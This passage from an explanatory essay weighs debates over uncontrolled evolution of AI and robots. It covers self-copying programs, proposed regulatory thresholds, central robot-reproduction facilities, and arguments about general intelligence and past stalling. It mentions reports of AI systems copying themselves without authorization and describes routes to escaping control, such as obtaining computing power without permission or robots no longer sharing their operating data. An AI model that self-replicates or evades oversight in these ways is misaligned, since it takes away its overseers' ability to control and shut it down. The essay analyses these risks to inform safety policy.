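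The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts consider the collapse of society possible, regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm that can come from doing without a technology. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the disagreement matters mainly for measures with greater drawbacks, such as complete central control of AI reproduction, which would be hard to combine with models that anyone can download.

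### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

Everyone in this exchange agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues think it may be close, and cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorization. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks they overstate how close it is, because people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems.

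A program that can copy itself can't necessarily evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) searched 3 billion random programs in Avida, the platform for self-copying programs, and started evolutionary experiments with 170 that could copy themselves. Most could evolve, but some could not. Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, so a self-copying AI would need a source of variation to evolve. Rewriting its own instructions or code might provide one.

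For an ecosystem setting to last, copies would have to obtain computing power without permission, pass on their changes, and multiply faster than people remove them. A demonstration of copying establishes only one of these abilities. Even a lineage with all of them would start with traits it had under human control. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, and suggests that feral AI would keep much of its earlier docility. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether docile copies spread as well as others.

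Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI that improves itself would probably plan its changes, so its evolution would be no more blind than breeding by people. This is a reason not to call the process Darwinian, but not a reason to think it is safe, because an AI would be doing the breeding instead of people.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They propose assessing five properties:

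- whether it can copy itself or create new instances without help
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging its parts
- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity or survival select among the variants
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud computers or robots

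They also propose recording each system's ancestry and setting conditions for release. For instance, a system could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant and show in advance that they could shut it down.

The list is useful because it covers the whole system around a model. An unchanging model can still belong to an evolving system if its prompts and memory change and pass to new copies. But the list includes benchmarks as a selection pressure, so a closely supervised breeding experiment could have most of the five properties. Regulators would also need to ask who can stop the copying. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their release conditions are mostly rules that a system either meets or doesn't, and they give no number for how much variation or copying is too much. One candidate is the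 average number of new copies that each copy leaves without human help, since a population tends to die out when that average is below 1.

### Robots that reproduce

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robot Evolution* that evolving robots could do physical harm with no more than an animal's intelligence. They describe three risks. The first is multiplication, in which robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or materials, like a plague of locusts. The second is maladaptation, in which robots evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, such as taking houses apart for the stones. The third is domination, in which robots become better than people at making decisions and start to arrange human life, perhaps kindly, as parents do for a child.

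Their main proposal is that robots should reproduce only in one or a few central facilities. Staff there could limit the number built each day, test new robots before release and shut down reproduction altogether. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project already builds its robots centrally.

A central facility is the main safeguard against runaway multiplication. If it builds two robots a day, it adds 730 in a year, however many robots already exist. If each robot could instead build one copy of itself a month, a single robot would become 4,096 in a year. Robots can't yet print their own offspring, because no 3D printer can make a complete robot with its processor, battery and motors. Eiben and colleagues expect this to change. They consider reproduction outside the facility very unlikely but conceivable, and suggest controlling the supply of some essential ingredient.

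Central facilities give less protection against the other two risks. Tests catch a maladapted robot only if it misbehaves during them, and a limit on the number of robots won't stop people from handing decisions to robots that seem wiser. New behaviour may also evolve without new bodies. In Bredeche and Montanier's experiments, robots sent controllers to one another, so a facility that controlled only the building of robots would not control that kind of evolution.

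Eiben and colleagues also suggest simulating evolution in advance, though they say accurate predictions are not currently possible. Another option is to give robots safe goals, but staff would have to check these in every new robot because evolution could change them. They consider it more realistic that robots would escape control by no longer sharing their operating data than by reproducing secretly. They propose compulsory recorders like those in aircraft.

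### Does the danger require general intelligence?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Their reason is that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that would run on a computer.

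One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model of them. Floreano and Mondada likewise evolved controllers on a real robot without modelling its corridor. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly respond that anything evolved in a computer is still an algorithm. But to rule out general intelligence, they would have to show that no algorithm can match human abilities, even one that works differently from the brain. That is a stronger claim than that no algorithm can reproduce the workings of the brain.

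Even if their conclusion were correct, much of the danger would remain. It would undercut predictions that depend on AI surpassing people in every kind of thinking, as Hendrycks's fourth premise does, but a self-copying program that takes over computers, or robots that multiply like locusts, would still be dangerous because neither needs general intelligence.

### Does past stalling prove future safety?

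Artificial evolution has repeatedly stalled, but whether evolving AI will therefore stay harmless depends on whether future systems will stall too and whether a system that stalls is safe.

The first inference has some support but is far from proven. If 30 independent systems each had a 9.5% chance of continuing to progress, there would still be a 5% chance that all 30 would stall. Seeing 30 stalls therefore wouldn't confidently rule out a risk of that size for the next system, even if it resembled the earlier ones. Newer systems may not resemble them, since some use language models to write their variants. *Enhanced POET* also showed that changing what a system can express may let progress continue where it had levelled off.

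The second inference fails because harm can come before evolution stalls. Tierra eventually produced only minor variations, but parasites had already evolved by then. Existing forms can also keep multiplying after new ones stop appearing.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry end their *PNAS* paper with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". Boudry recounts the story and adds that Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same day. Experts can be wrong to dismiss a technology, as Rutherford was, but his mistake doesn't make any other technology more likely, and many predicted inventions have never arrived.

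The stalling of past digital evolution experiments counts most against the idea that a population of simple programs, left to itself, will become more capable than people. Nothing close to that has happened since Tierra began around 1990. The stalling is much weaker evidence about AI agents that can already write programs and operate computers, because they wouldn't have to evolve those abilities first.
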